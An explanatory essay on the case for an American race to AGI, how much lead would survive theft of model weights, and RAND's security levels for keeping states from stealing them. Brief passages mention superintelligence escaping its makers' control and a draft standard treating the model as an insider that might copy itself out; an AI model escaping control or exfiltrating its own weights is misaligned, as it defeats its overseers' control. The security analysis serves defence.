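# Arguments for racing to AGI and the security of frontier model weights

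## What is the case for racing to AGI, and what does it assume about security?

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is an AI at least as capable as skilled humans in nearly all cognitive work. Several American companies are trying to build it, with Chinese companies some months behind. Since 2024, some strategists, officials and commentators in the United States have argued that the country should speed up its AI development to reach AGI before China and benefit from being ahead. The difficulty with this race-to-lead argument is that the AGI would be a computer file, so a rival could copy it and, with enough chips, run it too.

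### Model weights

A language model like the one behind ChatGPT is a very large mathematical function. It converts text into numbers, combines them with billions of stored numbers called weights, and predicts what text comes next. The weights start out random. During training, software feeds the model a passage, measures how far its prediction was from the real continuation, and adjusts the weights slightly to reduce the error. It repeats this over an enormous body of text, and later over tasks that a program or a person can score. When training ends, the developer saves the weights, which are the finished model. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher whose essay series *Situational Awareness* (2024) is the best-known case for racing, describes a model as "just a large file of numbers on a server".

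Nearly all the money spent on a model goes into finding its weights. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released a model that rivalled the best American ones. It claimed a training cost of $6 million, while American companies were spending tens of millions, according to 80,000 Hours, a careers-advice organisation that also publishes on AI risk. Aschenbrenner expects the clusters of chips behind AGI to cost tens or hundreds of billions. None of this spending makes the finished model harder to copy. 80,000 Hours describes four Chinese engineers who flew to Malaysia in 2025 with suitcases that each held 15 hard drives of training data. They had rented about 300 servers there, and planned to train a model on them and fly home with it. The case did not involve theft, but it gives an idea of how portable a finished model is.

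### The argument for a sprint

Aschenbrenner's argument depends on automated AI research, in which AI systems do the work of AI researchers. A company with such a system could run many copies at once, each helping to design a better successor, and progress could speed up sharply, which people in the field call an intelligence explosion. He sees this leading to superintelligence, an AI far beyond human ability in nearly all cognitive work. A lead, in this debate, is the time by which one side's best models are ahead of the other's, and he thinks a lead of even months on superintelligence could mean a decisive military advantage. If an authoritarian state is ahead, he argues, the survival of the free world is in question.

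The second half of his case concerns the AI itself. Superintelligence might escape its makers' control, and learning how to prevent that takes time. Only a country with a comfortable lead can slow down when development becomes dangerous. So a person who fears AI more than China still has a reason to want one side well ahead.

*Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025) opposes racing but offers two more arguments for it. If AGI would cure diseases and raise living standards, people are better off getting it sooner. Safety research may also depend on progress at the frontier, because researchers need powerful systems to study and because such systems could do some of the research. Slowing down would then slow the safety work as well.

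A newer argument for racing is that a country that falls behind in AI may never catch up. Thiessen (2026), in *The AI danger that matters most?*, a September *Washington Post* column, quotes Chris Brose, president of the defence company Anduril, on how AI differs from missiles. If the Soviet Union had pulled ahead in missiles, the United States could have closed the gap by building faster. But better AI helps to build better AI, so on Brose's account the leader's tools keep improving faster than those of the country behind.

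The argument has had official backing since November 2024. The first recommendation in the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission's *2024 Report to Congress* (2024) is that Congress fund a "Manhattan Project-like program" for "racing to and acquiring" AGI. All 12 members of the Commission, which advises Congress on the security side of trade with China, approved the report. The Commission defined AGI as a system that would surpass the sharpest human minds at every task, which is closer to superintelligence than to what most people mean by AGI.

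The White House published *America's AI Action Plan* (2025) in July 2025, with "Winning the Race" above the title and a comparison to the space race in the introduction. At the launch, David Sacks, then the President's adviser on AI, called the consequences of losing "unthinkable", as Goldman (2025) reported for *Fortune*. Fox Business' *Ex-White House ‘AI czar’ warns US could lose AI race to China* reports that in June 2026, after leaving the post, Sacks objected to an "FDA for AI", a regulator that would vet models as the Food and Drug Administration vets medicines. He said the United States was only six to nine months ahead, so "every month counts". A rule that delayed American developers by three months would remove between a third and a half of such a lead.

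### Four premises, and a fifth

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum set out what someone has to believe for all this to add up to a reason to race:

1. AGI, or some other AI of comparable power, is technically feasible soon.
2. Controlling AGI while competitors do not gives its holder a decisive strategic advantage, a superiority large enough to let the holder dominate all rivals.
3. A nation's security and prosperity depend on who gets that advantage.
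4. Some other actor is racing to AGI too, or probably will.

They write that, given these, advocates see the situation as a prisoner's dilemma. In their illustration, each country gets 3 points if both hold back and 2 if both race. A country that races alone gets 4, and the one it leaves behind gets 0. Both would prefer mutual restraint to a mutual race, but each scores higher by racing whatever the other does (4 rather than 3 if the other holds back, 2 rather than 0 if it races), so both race. The numbers only rank the outcomes, and the two philosophers go on to dispute the ranking.

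The evidence for the fourth premise is weaker than the rhetoric suggests. *China Hawks are Manufacturing an AI Arms Race*, a freelance journalist's post in *The Obsolete Newsletter*, called the Commission's evidence "threadbare" on the day the report came out. The Commission describes a Chinese drive for global dominance in several industries, including AI, but a country can pursue that without a crash programme for AGI. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum doubted in 2025 that a race to AGI was under way. Even Aschenbrenner thought in 2024 that the Chinese Communist Party probably did not yet take AGI fully seriously, though he expected that to change.

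Even if all four premises are true, they do not show that the first country to reach AGI will stay ahead long enough to benefit. Suppose the leader needs time D to turn AGI into an advantage that its rival cannot undo, and the rival has an equally good model time L after the leader. Reaching AGI first gives the leader this advantage only if L is longer than D. If the rival has to do its own research, L depends on how fast it works, but if it can steal the weights, L shrinks to the time it needs to steal them and get the model running.

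So the argument has a fifth premise, that the leader can keep its lead. This is partly implicit in the words "while competitors do not" in the second premise. The payoffs of 4 and 0 also depend on it, since they describe the case where one country has AGI and the other does not.

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum make much the same point by asking how large a lead a country would need. Advocates of racing seem to assume that AI at some level of capability would beat everything below it, including AI just one level behind. The two philosophers think progress may be smoother, so that a country at level 30 might dominate one at level 15 but not one at level 29. A decisive advantage would then require a large lead, and they doubt that anyone could keep one, first because a capable state could steal the technology.

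Brose's point about self-improvement makes the fifth premise more important. If each generation of AI is the tool for building the next, a country that falls behind may never catch up through its own research, but it can get the leader's tool by copying the leader's model. Aschenbrenner worries most that China will steal the weights of an automated AI researcher just before an intelligence explosion, eliminating the American lead.

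### A sprint, or a general advantage?

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum count a policy as racing only if its main purpose is to reach AGI before anyone else, so a country can want better AI than its rivals without racing. They point out that a race needs a finish line, which is why nobody speaks of a GDP race. A decisive strategic advantage would be a finish line. Without such an advantage, the country that comes second loses some trade and influence but may catch up later.

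Most of the Action Plan fits the milder aim better, although they list it among the calls to race and its title and talk of dominance invite that reading. The White House wants faster permits for data centres, a larger electricity grid, exports of American AI to allies and quicker adoption in fields such as health care. It holds that whoever has the largest AI "ecosystem" will set global standards and reap the economic and military benefits. It also encourages open-weight models, whose developers publish the weights for anyone to download, arguing that they could become the world's standard in some areas of business and research. Publishing weights is sensible for a country that wants others to build on its technology, but a country that wanted to be the only one with AGI would defeat that aim by publishing the model.

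The fifth premise therefore matters much more to the sprint than to the milder aim. Theft of a model can defeat the purpose of the sprint, whereas under the milder aim it is a commercial and military loss, perhaps a serious one.

### What a lead is for

Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, wrote that a Chinese lead in AI would be a grave danger. *The Race to What?* (Bauschard, 2026) asks him which capabilities a country should lead on, by how much, and for how long. The answers depend on what the country means to do with its lead, and advocates of racing have at least three uses in mind.

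Of the arguments for racing, the one from deterrence has the weakest requirements. A country deters attack if an attacker would expect to lose more than it gained, and rough parity with its rival may be enough for that. Bauschard, who is sceptical about talk of a race, accepts that democracies need enough technological and military strength to deter attack. Theft of model weights weakens this argument less than the others because, although it strengthens the rival, the victim still has its own copy of the model.

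The lead must be longer if it is meant to provide time to make AI safe. Ben Buchanan, a former White House adviser on AI, argues in GZERO Media's *The high-stakes race to control AI, with Ben Buchanan* that the United States should build a lead over China and then use it to put safety first. Aschenbrenner thinks a lead of one to two years would leave a reasonable margin, while one to two months would leave none. He would use the margin for things like an extra six months of research into keeping superintelligence under control, or preparing defences against new weapons.

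Using a lead in this way shortens it, and the current US lead is already short. 80,000 Hours estimates it at about six and a half months, because China's best models now do about as well across dozens of tests as American models did that long ago. If China kept up its pace, a six-month pause would leave the United States about two weeks ahead.

Domination needs the longest lead of the three. The leader would have to turn better software into power that its rivals could not resist even with armies and nuclear weapons. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum cite work by Jeffrey Ding and Allan Dafoe on earlier general-purpose technologies, which suggests that this conversion tends to be slow. Aschenbrenner expects it to be fast. But even if his "months" are enough for conquest, they come on top of the year or two he wants for safety, because a state cannot dominate anyone with a system it does not control.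 A state willing to gamble could skip the safety work and manage with a shorter lead, and Aschenbrenner fears that China would do so.

### Who states the condition

Aschenbrenner states the fifth premise explicitly. He writes that the trillions of dollars and the best minds won't matter if China can simply steal the result, and that an America that cannot protect its weights is "just building AGI for the CCP". He also wants to protect algorithmic insights, the methods and know-how for building a model, years before the weights, because companies are developing them now. He would accept slower research in exchange for security. If precautions slowed American research by a tenth, the country would keep nine tenths of its pace as an advantage over China, which he prefers to working at full speed and having everything stolen.

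The White House's *America's AI Action Plan* partly addresses security but does not make the race conditional on it. Its introduction warns that malicious actors could steal advanced technology, and the Plan recommends that defence, homeland-security and intelligence agencies help AI developers guard against hackers and disloyal insiders. The online summary adds the aim of stopping adversaries from "free-riding" on American innovation. The Plan's strictest language, about withstanding the most capable states, applies to data centres for military and intelligence use.

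The Commission recommended two specific measures to support its call for an AGI programme: long-term contracts and funding for AI, cloud and data-centre companies, and a "DX" rating, which gives a project priority with suppliers. Neither concerns the security of what the programme would build. As Fox Business reported it, Sacks's warning about lost months concerned only regulation. Television interviews leave little room for caveats, so his silence on security there does not show that he thinks it unimportant. But if a lead is so short that every month counts, the case for racing should also account for a theft that could erase the whole lead at once. 80,000 Hours finds a similar gap in his position on chips, because he pushed while in office to loosen the limits on Nvidia's sales abroad.

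Aschenbrenner reports and rejects one argument for leaving out the security condition, which is that the United States might stay slightly ahead even if its models leaked, by moving faster in other ways. He answers that China may be able to build larger data centres than the United States, in which case equal models could be enough for it to win, and that a narrow American win would still leave only a month or two for safety. He forecast that the companies would be close to superintelligence while still years away from the security they needed. The United States would then have to choose between continuing while China stole a copy and waiting for better security while its lead shrank.

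## How much of a lead would survive the theft of a model?

A rival that steals a model's weights gets the model as it was on the day of the theft and, with enough chips, can run it as well as its owner can. The rival does not get the owner's chips, the methods used to train the model, or the better model the owner is building. A theft therefore shortens a lead but does not always end it. How much of the lead remains depends on what the stolen model can do and how quickly the rival can make up for what it did not steal.

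### What the thief gets and lacks

A company needs chips to run a model as well as to train it. Each running copy occupies some of them, so the number of copies a country can run is roughly proportional to the number of chips it has. ChinaTalk's *Chinese AI Will Match America's* compares AI systems to remote employees. It estimates that the United States has about ten times China's compute (computing power), so it could employ about ten times as many of these workers even if the two countries' models were equally good.

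The training recipe consists of data, code and extensive practical knowledge about which methods work, and little of it is visible in the weights. According to RAND, an American policy research institute, labs hold this know-how in code, documents, messages and the expertise of their staff. That makes it harder to guard than a single file, but someone who steals only the weights does not get most of it. A rival can also steal the methods, or train its own model on the outputs of the leader's, but these are separate operations from stealing the weights.

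Frontier labs also replace their best models every few months, so a rival that can run a stolen model but not improve it soon falls behind again.

Aschenbrenner wrote in *Situational Awareness* that stealing GPT-4, which OpenAI had released in 2023, would do little for China without the methods used to build it. Unlike GPT-4, an automated AI researcher could do the work of the people who built it. A stolen one would therefore supply much of the expertise that the thief had failed to steal, and even a country that had been far behind could use it to start its own intelligence explosion.

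If the United States still finished ahead after such a theft, its lead might be only a month or two, not the year or two that Aschenbrenner wants for safety work. With so little time, a government cannot stop to fix a dangerous system without losing its lead. If it expects the thief to skip safety precautions, it also has a reason to skip them.

### The theft of Agent-2

The most detailed account of such a theft is fictional. *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Lifland, Larsen and colleagues, 2025) is a month-by-month scenario of how superhuman AI might arrive, informed by trend extrapolations and about 25 tabletop exercises. It describes the part after 2026 as much less certain than the part before. In the story, the leading American company is OpenBrain and its Chinese rival is DeepCent.

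By the middle of 2026 in this scenario, China has about 12% of the world's AI compute and DeepCent is six months behind. Chinese intelligence believes it can steal OpenBrain's weights, but perhaps only once, because OpenBrain would notice and tighten its security. China's leaders have to decide when to do it. OpenBrain's current model, Agent-1, would speed up China's research by nearly half. A later model would be more valuable, but by then they might not be able to steal it. They wait, and in February 2027 they steal Agent-2, which can triple the pace of OpenBrain's work on algorithms.

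DeepCent is still behind after the theft. Its engineers have to get Agent-2 running efficiently while OpenBrain uses thousands of copies of the same model to develop Agent-3. By August DeepCent has deployed the stolen model and trained it further. It is now two months behind, but it is moving at only half of OpenBrain's pace, "mainly due to the compute deficit". China has pooled nearly all its chips, which amount to 10% of the world's compute. OpenBrain has 20%, and all American companies together have 70%. The White House has a contingency plan to take data centres from the other American companies and give them to OpenBrain, which would raise its share to 50%.

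So the scenario supports both sides of the argument. Theft removes most of the lead within months, and compute then begins to restore it. But this recovery depends on the assumption in *Security Forecast* (Dean, 2025), a supplement to the scenario, that the leader's best model is successfully stolen only once. The American government learns of the theft within a month and begins a top-priority effort that takes about a year to make the weights safe from the most capable states. DeepCent does not steal Agent-3 or Agent-4 during that year. In AI Futures Project's *What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control?*, a later scenario from the same group, China is again more than six months behind and again steals Agent-2. Because the later scenario reuses the assumption, it adds no independent evidence that there would be only one theft.

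### A worked example

A simple model can vary these assumptions one at a time, but it first needs a definition of the gap. *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* (scaling01) distinguishes two. The backward-looking gap is how long ago the leader had a model as good as the rival's best model today. The forward-looking gap is how long the rival will take to reach the leader's present level, which is less certain because it is a forecast. Most published figures are backward-looking, and even those are rough because labs release models weeks or months apart. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (Barnett and Scher, 2025) names a maintained lead as one condition for a successful American AGI project, and lists how to measure that lead among the questions that still need research.

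Suppose, for illustration, that the leader is 12 months ahead by the backward-looking measure and improves its models at a steady pace. The rival steals a model that the leader finished one month earlier and needs two months to put it to use. By then, the rival's best model is one the leader finished three months ago, so the gap has fallen from 12 months to 3.

If the rival now advances at half the leader's pace, it falls behind by another half a month every month. The gap has to grow by nine months to reach 12 again, and this takes 18 months. More generally, if the rival's pace is a fraction *r* of the leader's, the gap *t* months after the stolen model comes into use is

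gap = 3 + (1 − *r*) × *t*.

The table gives the result for several values of *r*. The last two columns cover repeated theft, where a newly stolen model, again three months old, comes into use at regular intervals.

| Rival's pace relative to the leader's | Months until the gap is 12 again after one theft | Largest gap with a newly stolen model every 12 months | Largest gap with a newly stolen model every 6 months |
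|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (it only runs what it steals) | 9 | 15 | 9 |
| 1/4 | 12 | 12 | 7.5 |
| 1/2 | 18 | 9 | 6 |
| 3/4 | 36 | 6 | 4.5 |
| 1 | never | 3 | 3 |

How long a rival benefits from a single theft depends almost entirely on how fast it progresses afterward. A rival moving at half the leader's speed loses its gains in a year and a half, while one at three-quarters speed keeps some of them for three years. Compute matters because it helps determine the rival's speed.

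Repeated theft limits the lead. If a rival starts using a newly stolen model every six months, and each model is three months old by then, the rival is never more than nine months behind, even if it does no research. A leader that wanted a full year to make its systems safe would not have enough time. Working faster would not lengthen the lead, because each new copy would still be three months old. Only better security would help, by making thefts rarer or forcing the thief to settle for older models.

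In this model, even a single theft permanently reduces the lead. Suppose the rival moves at half the leader's speed throughout. Without the theft, the gap would grow to 13 months by the time the stolen model came into use, and to 22 months a year and a half later. With the theft, it would be 3 months and then 12. The leader would have regained its original lead, but would still be ten months short of where it would have been without the theft.

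In this model, the leader's advantage also depends on the date of the theft. If a half-speed rival starts using a stolen model 18 months before the leader reaches AGI, the leader will be 12 months of progress ahead when it gets there. If the rival starts using one just before the leader reaches AGI, the lead will be three months of progress, which the rival would need six months to cover through its own research. Unless the rival stole again, the leader would have about six months to turn AGI into a lasting advantage.

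The model's weakest assumption is that the rival's research pace, *r*, stays constant. Stealing an automated researcher could raise *r* just when the gap is smallest, though stealing a chatbot would barely affect the pace. How much *r* rose would depend on how many copies and experiments the rival could run, both of which require chips.

### Does compute preserve the lead?

If chips are what a thief lacks most, an advantage in compute might keep the United States ahead even after a theft. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, calls access to chips the most important ingredient in developing AI. It argues that Chinese labs have come close to American ones only through talent, loopholes in export controls and large-scale copying from American models. Anthropic competes with those labs, so it has an interest in this explanation, but independent estimates do show a very large American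 advantage in compute.

The highest estimate in recent use is from 80,000 Hours, which gives the United States roughly 16 times China's AI computing power. Heffernan (2026), in *United States vs China*, an article on a financial news site, traces that figure to the Institute for Progress, a think tank, and describes it as a ratio of training compute. Counts of all AI chips give a lower ratio. In *Geopolitics of AI*, Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI trends, estimates from customs and production data that about 72% of the compute since 2022 has ended up in the United States and about 10% in China, including chips that China makes itself, a ratio of about 7 to 1. Dan Wang gives the same ratio in Freedom Frequency's *America and China*, published by the Hoover Institution in November 2026.

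The cumulative count may understate the American advantage in new chips. Banyan Hill's *Chart of the Week*, an investment newsletter that reproduces Epoch's yearly data, shows the American share of new compute rising from 60–63% in 2022–2024 to 78% in the first half of 2026. But counting chips by location leaves out those that Chinese companies rent in Malaysia, Singapore or Norway. Renting is their largest source of American computing power, according to 80,000 Hours. A range of 7 to 16 is about as precise as the evidence allows.

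These ratios compare countries, but a theft helps one organisation compete with another. American compute belongs to many companies, and Epoch AI finds that most of the world's AI compute probably does not go to frontier AI. It estimates that OpenAI had the equivalent of about 1.7 million H100s in spring 2026 (the H100 is an Nvidia chip that serves as a common unit). For China, its median estimate is 660,000 smuggled H100-equivalents by the end of 2025, which would be about a third of the country's total of roughly 2 million. These estimates are rough (the range for smuggled chips alone is 290,000 to 1.6 million), and American companies have continued to build. Still, if Beijing pooled all of China's chips, as it does in *AI 2027*, the pool might be about as large as the fleet of one leading American lab.

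China has not pooled its chips, which are spread over technology giants and several startups. The startups are far behind. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) reports that in 2025 Anthropic spent more than ten times as much on compute as the Chinese companies MiniMax and Zhipu together. But a stolen model would give China a good reason to start pooling, and the United States would have to pool as well to keep its full advantage. In the *AI 2027* scenario, the United States has seven times as much compute as China, which is close to Epoch's estimate of the real ratio, but OpenBrain has only twice as much as DeepCent.

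A long lead appears expensive to gain through computing power. 80,000 Hours reports that on computing power alone, China should be about 13 months behind. The actual gap is about half that, because Chinese companies train their models on the outputs of American ones. The Institute for Progress estimates that this closes about half the gap, as much as having four times as many chips would. Together, these figures imply that a 16-fold compute advantage is worth 13 months and a fourfold advantage about 6.5, so each doubling adds a little over three months. At that rate, a 7-to-1 advantage would be worth about nine months, and a two-year lead would require an advantage of more than 150 to 1. The rate comes from rough estimates and may not hold so far outside the range they cover.

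The record also gives some reason to doubt that a rival with fewer chips would advance at half the leader's pace. Epoch AI finds that Chinese models have trailed American ones by an average of seven months since 2023, with a minimum of four and a maximum of 14. If China had been moving at half speed, the gap would have grown by six months every year. Its pace has been close to 1 in the terms of the worked example, and at a pace of 1 the lead never recovers from a theft.

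But a follower may slow down once it has caught up. Chinese companies have kept up partly by imitating existing models, and a rival near the frontier has less to imitate. After a theft, it would probably fall back towards the distance behind the leader that its own compute and talent could sustain. Nobody has observed how long this takes. The half speed in *AI 2027* is a forecasters' guess for a rival with half the leader's compute.

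The gap has also moved quickly without any known theft of frontier weights. In July 2026, a new Kimi model from the Chinese company Moonshot prompted Axios to publish *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026). The article claimed less than its headline. It cited smuggled chips and Anthropic's accusation that Moonshot had copied from its models, and predicted that newer American systems would restore some distance, but concluded that China "can close the gap quickly". By November the direction had changed. Ahmed's *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* (2026) reported that export controls and a crackdown on copying could leave Chinese models up to nine months behind.

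A rival that had stolen a valuable model would also try to get more chips. So far, though, the evidence is against Aschenbrenner's fear that China would build the larger data centres. Epoch AI expects Huawei, China's leading chip designer, to produce less than 4% as much AI compute as Nvidia in 2026, and perhaps only 1% by 2028 if it cannot get foreign memory chips. Huawei's data centre at Horinger, in Inner Mongolia, has about 7% of the capacity of the world's largest. Smuggling adds to China's supply, but Epoch AI's work on chip ownership thought it unlikely to supply the millions of chips China would need to come close to the largest American cloud companies.

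Much of China's AI compute comes from American chips, and 80,000 Hours expects them to make up about two-thirds of it by the end of 2027, through legal sales, smuggling and rental. The US government therefore has some control over how fast China could advance after stealing a model. If it relies on China's shortage of compute to limit the damage from a theft, allowing more chips to be sold or rented to China weakens that defence.

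### Why acceleration makes each month count for more

The value of a lead depends on how much models improve in that time. If the leader's models improve at a rate *v* and the rival is *L* months behind, the difference in capability is about *v* × *L*. If *v* doubles, a three-month lead covers as much progress as a six-month lead did before.

AI progress has already sped up to some extent. Epoch AI combines many tests into a single index of capability, and the best score on it has grown about 90% faster since April 2024 than in the two years before. A six-month lead at the newer rate is the same gap in score as a lead of more than 11 months at the older one.

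An intelligence explosion would make the effect much larger, as the numbers in *AI 2027* illustrate. The scenario uses a multiplier to describe how much AI speeds up research. With a multiplier of 10, a company makes as much progress on algorithms in one month as unaided people would in ten. In the six months before the theft, OpenBrain's multiplier is between about 1.5 and 3, so DeepCent's six-month gap is equivalent to 9 to 18 months of unaided progress. By August 2027 the gap is only two months, but the multiplier has risen from 10 to 25 during them, so the gap is equivalent to 20 to 50 months of unaided progress. By this measure, DeepCent is further behind in August than it was before the theft, though it would be even further behind if it had stolen nothing.

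Acceleration therefore makes a stolen model go out of date faster, and the thief falls further behind with each week spent getting it to run. But if the model itself drives the acceleration, the thief speeds up too, and the leader loses the months when a lead would have been most valuable. When progress is that fast, even a short lead could look decisive to the country about to come second. In *My Takeaways From AI 2027*, an Astral Codex Ten post by Scott Alexander, who helped write the AI 2027 scenario, a forecast that America will reach superintelligence three months before China is enough to make China consider strikes on American data centres.

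### The Soviet bomb

The best-documented theft of a strategic technology helped the thief, but less than one might expect. In 1945, Klaus Fuchs, a physicist at Los Alamos, gave Soviet intelligence a detailed description of the American plutonium bomb. The first Soviet bomb, tested in August 1949, was close to a copy of it.

David Holloway judged in *Stalin and the Bomb* (1994) that the Soviet Union could have built a bomb by 1951 or 1952 without this intelligence, which implies that spying saved it two to three years. The US Congress's Joint Committee on Atomic Energy had estimated in 1951 that the spies saved at least 18 months. The American lead was about four years. On these estimates, it would have been between five and a half and seven years without the spying, so espionage removed between a quarter and two-fifths of the lead.

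Four years still passed between the description and the test, because the Soviet Union had to find uranium, build reactors and separate plutonium. Its first production reactor did not start until 1948. No document could replace that industry, and its nearest equivalent in AI is a supply of advanced chips. This supports the view that a lead can survive a theft.

But Fuchs passed on a design, and someone who steals weights has the finished product. Aschenbrenner asks his readers to imagine that the Nazis had received an exact duplicate of every atomic bomb made at Los Alamos. With duplicates, they would not have needed mines or reactors. Stolen weights fall between a design and a duplicate bomb, because the thief does not have to make the model but does need chips to run it. China already has perhaps 2 million H100-equivalents, whereas the Soviet Union had no reactor in 1945. The delay after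 a theft of weights would therefore probably be months rather than years.

### Why stolen designs seldom suffice

The political scientists Andrea Gilli and Mauro Gilli offer a more general reason for optimism about leads in "Why China Has Not Caught Up Yet" (*International Security*, 2019). They argue that advanced weapons have become harder to copy because they are far more complex, whereas many scholars had assumed that globalisation and cyber espionage would let rising powers copy them cheaply. A combat aircraft had hundreds of components in the 1930s and has about 300,000 today. When so many parts interact, a small flaw in one causes trouble in others. Engineers learn to deal with this mainly through experience, and much of what they learn never appears in a blueprint. A state that steals the blueprint still needs its own laboratories, suppliers and experienced teams.

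They compare two attempts to catch up. Before the First World War, Germany matched Britain's new battleship, the *Dreadnought*, within a few years, because an industrial country could adapt its existing shipyards and skills. China has had much more trouble matching the American F-22 fighter, despite extensive espionage and decades of investment. Its engineers struggled most with the engines, whose performance depends on materials and manufacturing methods that a drawing does not convey.

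Much of this argument does not apply to model weights. The two authors describe the difficulty of turning a design into a working object, but a trained model is already a working object, and a digital copy of it is exact. Open-weight models provide some evidence for this. Most Chinese companies release their best models this way, and as 80,000 Hours points out, people around the world build on them, including in the United States. They do not need the engineers who trained the models. A stolen model would be harder to run, since its owner may have written software for particular chips that the thief does not have, but a competent Chinese lab could probably solve that problem in weeks or months.

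The argument applies much better to the next model, because to build it the thief needs data, methods and the judgement of people who have trained such systems before, which resemble the unwritten skill of an engine maker. China has more of that skill than a typical imitator, because its labs already train models only months behind. Gilli and Gilli's own comparison suggests that such a rival can make good use of what it steals, as Germany could with battleships.

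An automated AI researcher would weaken even this protection. A stolen fighter jet cannot design its successor or teach its new owners to build an engine, but a model that does the work of AI researchers might do the equivalent, giving a rival experience that would otherwise take years to build up. The model would not necessarily be able to describe how it was trained, and it would still need chips for experiments, so the thief could not count on repeating the leader's progress at the same speed.

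## What level of security would keep a leading state out?

How often a rival can steal a model depends on the lab's defences and on how much the rival will spend to beat them. Measures that stop a criminal gang may barely slow an intelligence service, so specialists describe a lab's security by the strongest attacker it could keep out. The usual scale in this debate comes from *Securing AI Model Weights* (RAND, 2024).

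### Five levels of security

Sella Nevo and five co-authors interviewed 32 experts for it. Fourteen worked at frontier labs, eight of them in security, and four more had worked at one before. The others came from national-security agencies, the security industry and the study of insider threats.

They compiled 38 attack vectors, distinct methods that could bring a thief closer to the weights, from the interviews and from records of past attacks on all sorts of computer systems. These fall into nine categories. Four cover conventional hacking: running unauthorised code, using stolen credentials, breaking the system that controls access, and finding a way around it. The others are attacks specific to AI systems, eavesdropping and other unusual routes into data or networks, physical entry, tampering with suppliers, and recruiting or coercing people. Attackers have already used the vast majority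 of the 38 methods. A lab has to defend against all nine categories, because money spent on one, such as making software secure, does not make up for a gap in another, such as employees who could be bribed.

The experts then scored, from 1 to 5, how feasible each method was for five classes of attacker. RAND assigned each defence to the lowest security level whose attackers could use the method that the defence blocks, and adjusted these assignments in further rounds with the experts. Eight of the methods were probably out of reach for the three weaker classes but feasible for states. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), a sequel about protecting research methods, reprints the definitions of the attackers, which the table condenses.

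| Level | Whom it should stop | Scale of one operation | Typical measures |
|---|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs | One person with limited expertise, several days, up to $1,000 | Modern cloud services, multifactor login |
| SL2 | Professionals looking for easy targets | One capable person, several weeks, up to $10,000 | Industry best practice throughout, weights kept only on servers |
| SL3 | Criminal syndicates, industrial spies, disloyal insiders | Ten professionals, several months, up to $1 million (insiders have less money but more access) | Few people with access, software that makes the weights hard to copy |
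| SL4 | Standard operations by leading intelligence agencies | 100 specialists, a year, up to $10 million | Limits built into hardware, weights encrypted even while in use |
| SL5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable states | 1,000 specialists with expertise years ahead of public knowledge, several years, up to $1 billion | Weights on a completely isolated network |

Each level includes the measures of the levels below it. RAND also asks for two independent layers of security at SL3, four at SL4 and eight at SL5. If each layer stopped half of the attackers who reached it, a quarter would get through two layers and 1 in 256 would get through eight. This calculation only works if the layers are independent, and an insider with legitimate access may already be past several of them.

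The table lists a leading state at both SL4 and SL5, depending on how much it wants the model. The top cyber powers can each run more than 100 standard operations a year, but only a handful of operations worldwide get the effort that SL5 is meant to withstand. Someone who believes that AGI will decide the balance of power should expect China to make stealing the model one of that handful. A stronger case for racing therefore requires a higher level of security.

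Keeping a leading state out may require more than SL5. The top class of attacker is defined by an operation budget of $1 billion, which is small compared with the cost of the clusters that Aschenbrenner expects AGI to need. A state that saw the weights as decisive could spend several times that budget.

### What RAND claims for SL5

RAND defines a system at each of the four lower levels as one that "can likely thwart" the corresponding class of attackers. It defines SL5 more cautiously, as a system that "could plausibly be claimed to thwart" most of the leading cyber powers' top-priority operations. In 2024, RAND wrote that achieving SL5 was "currently not possible" and that a lab would probably need help from the national-security community to do so. It thought that standard products and practices could not defend an internet-connected system against a determined and capable state.

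The experts largely agreed on what SL1 and SL2 should contain but disagreed about the higher levels, most of all the top of the scale. Some thought the SL3 measures would be enough against every attacker, while others thought no system could seriously hinder a top-priority state operation. Some wanted to cut the number of people with access to the weights to the low tens, while others considered this unnecessary or unworkable. *Securing AI Model Weights*, a summary by Irregular, the security company whose chief executive co-wrote the report, accordingly calls the recommended measures preliminary and says that they "roughly achieve" each level.

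The best evidence about state attacks is secret. Several national-security experts told RAND that the public never learned of the vast majority of the top state operations they knew about. An estimate of security based on known attacks will therefore be too optimistic. Price estimates can also make a lab look safer than it is. It might cost $500,000 to buy or develop a way into a popular web browser, but a state that already has one for other purposes can use it against a lab at little extra cost.

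SL5 also conflicts with how labs make money, because a company that sells access to a model has to connect it to customers. RAND's 2024 design completely isolates all copies of the weights except those that serve customers. RAND says that protecting those copies to the same standard needs more research.

RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* (2026) offers a partial solution in the form of SL5 facilities built only to run finished models. They would use devices that let data flow in only one direction and mathematical proofs that critical components behave as designed. The paper says builders could start now, using proven technology. But the facilities would have limited connectivity, fixed software and few visitors, so RAND recommends them for national security, emergency response and pilot projects. They would be poorly suited to research and training, because the code for that work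 changes constantly.

### The draft SL5 Standard

In March 2026 the SL5 Task Force, a non-profit group founded a year earlier, published the first draft of a security standard for whole labs, including training and research. In the draft, the group thanks OpenAI's head of security, two former government security officials and several other current or former company security chiefs, among others, but notes that this does not imply their endorsement. The Institute for Security and Technology's web page *The Security Level 5 Taskforce* lists a roadmap and working prototypes among the group's other goals.

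*SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) assumes RAND's strongest attacker, which has the equivalent of about 1,000 experts working for years, up to $1 billion and the infrastructure of a state. It is mainly meant for a lab close to fully automated AI research. Such a lab would gain more from using its model internally than from selling access to it, so it could more easily take the model offline. The standard aims to protect the weights, the research software and the model's outputs, which a rival could use to train its own model. It also treats the model as a possible insider that might try to copy itself out, though this version has no measures specifically against that.

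The lab's most sensitive work happens on an air-gapped network, one with no connection to the outside. This network contains weight enclaves, separate zones for the weights and for the machines that train, run or study the model. Each enclave is in a single building and runs only code that the lab has tested and cryptographically signed. Researchers cannot write and run code there interactively. Experiments that the model designs itself run in confined environments outside the enclave.

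Hardware at the edge of each enclave caps how much data can leave per second. Weights take up terabytes, while a model's answers are mostly text, which takes up little space. A low enough cap therefore lets the answers out but makes copying the weights take years, even if the thief has beaten every other defence and nobody has noticed.

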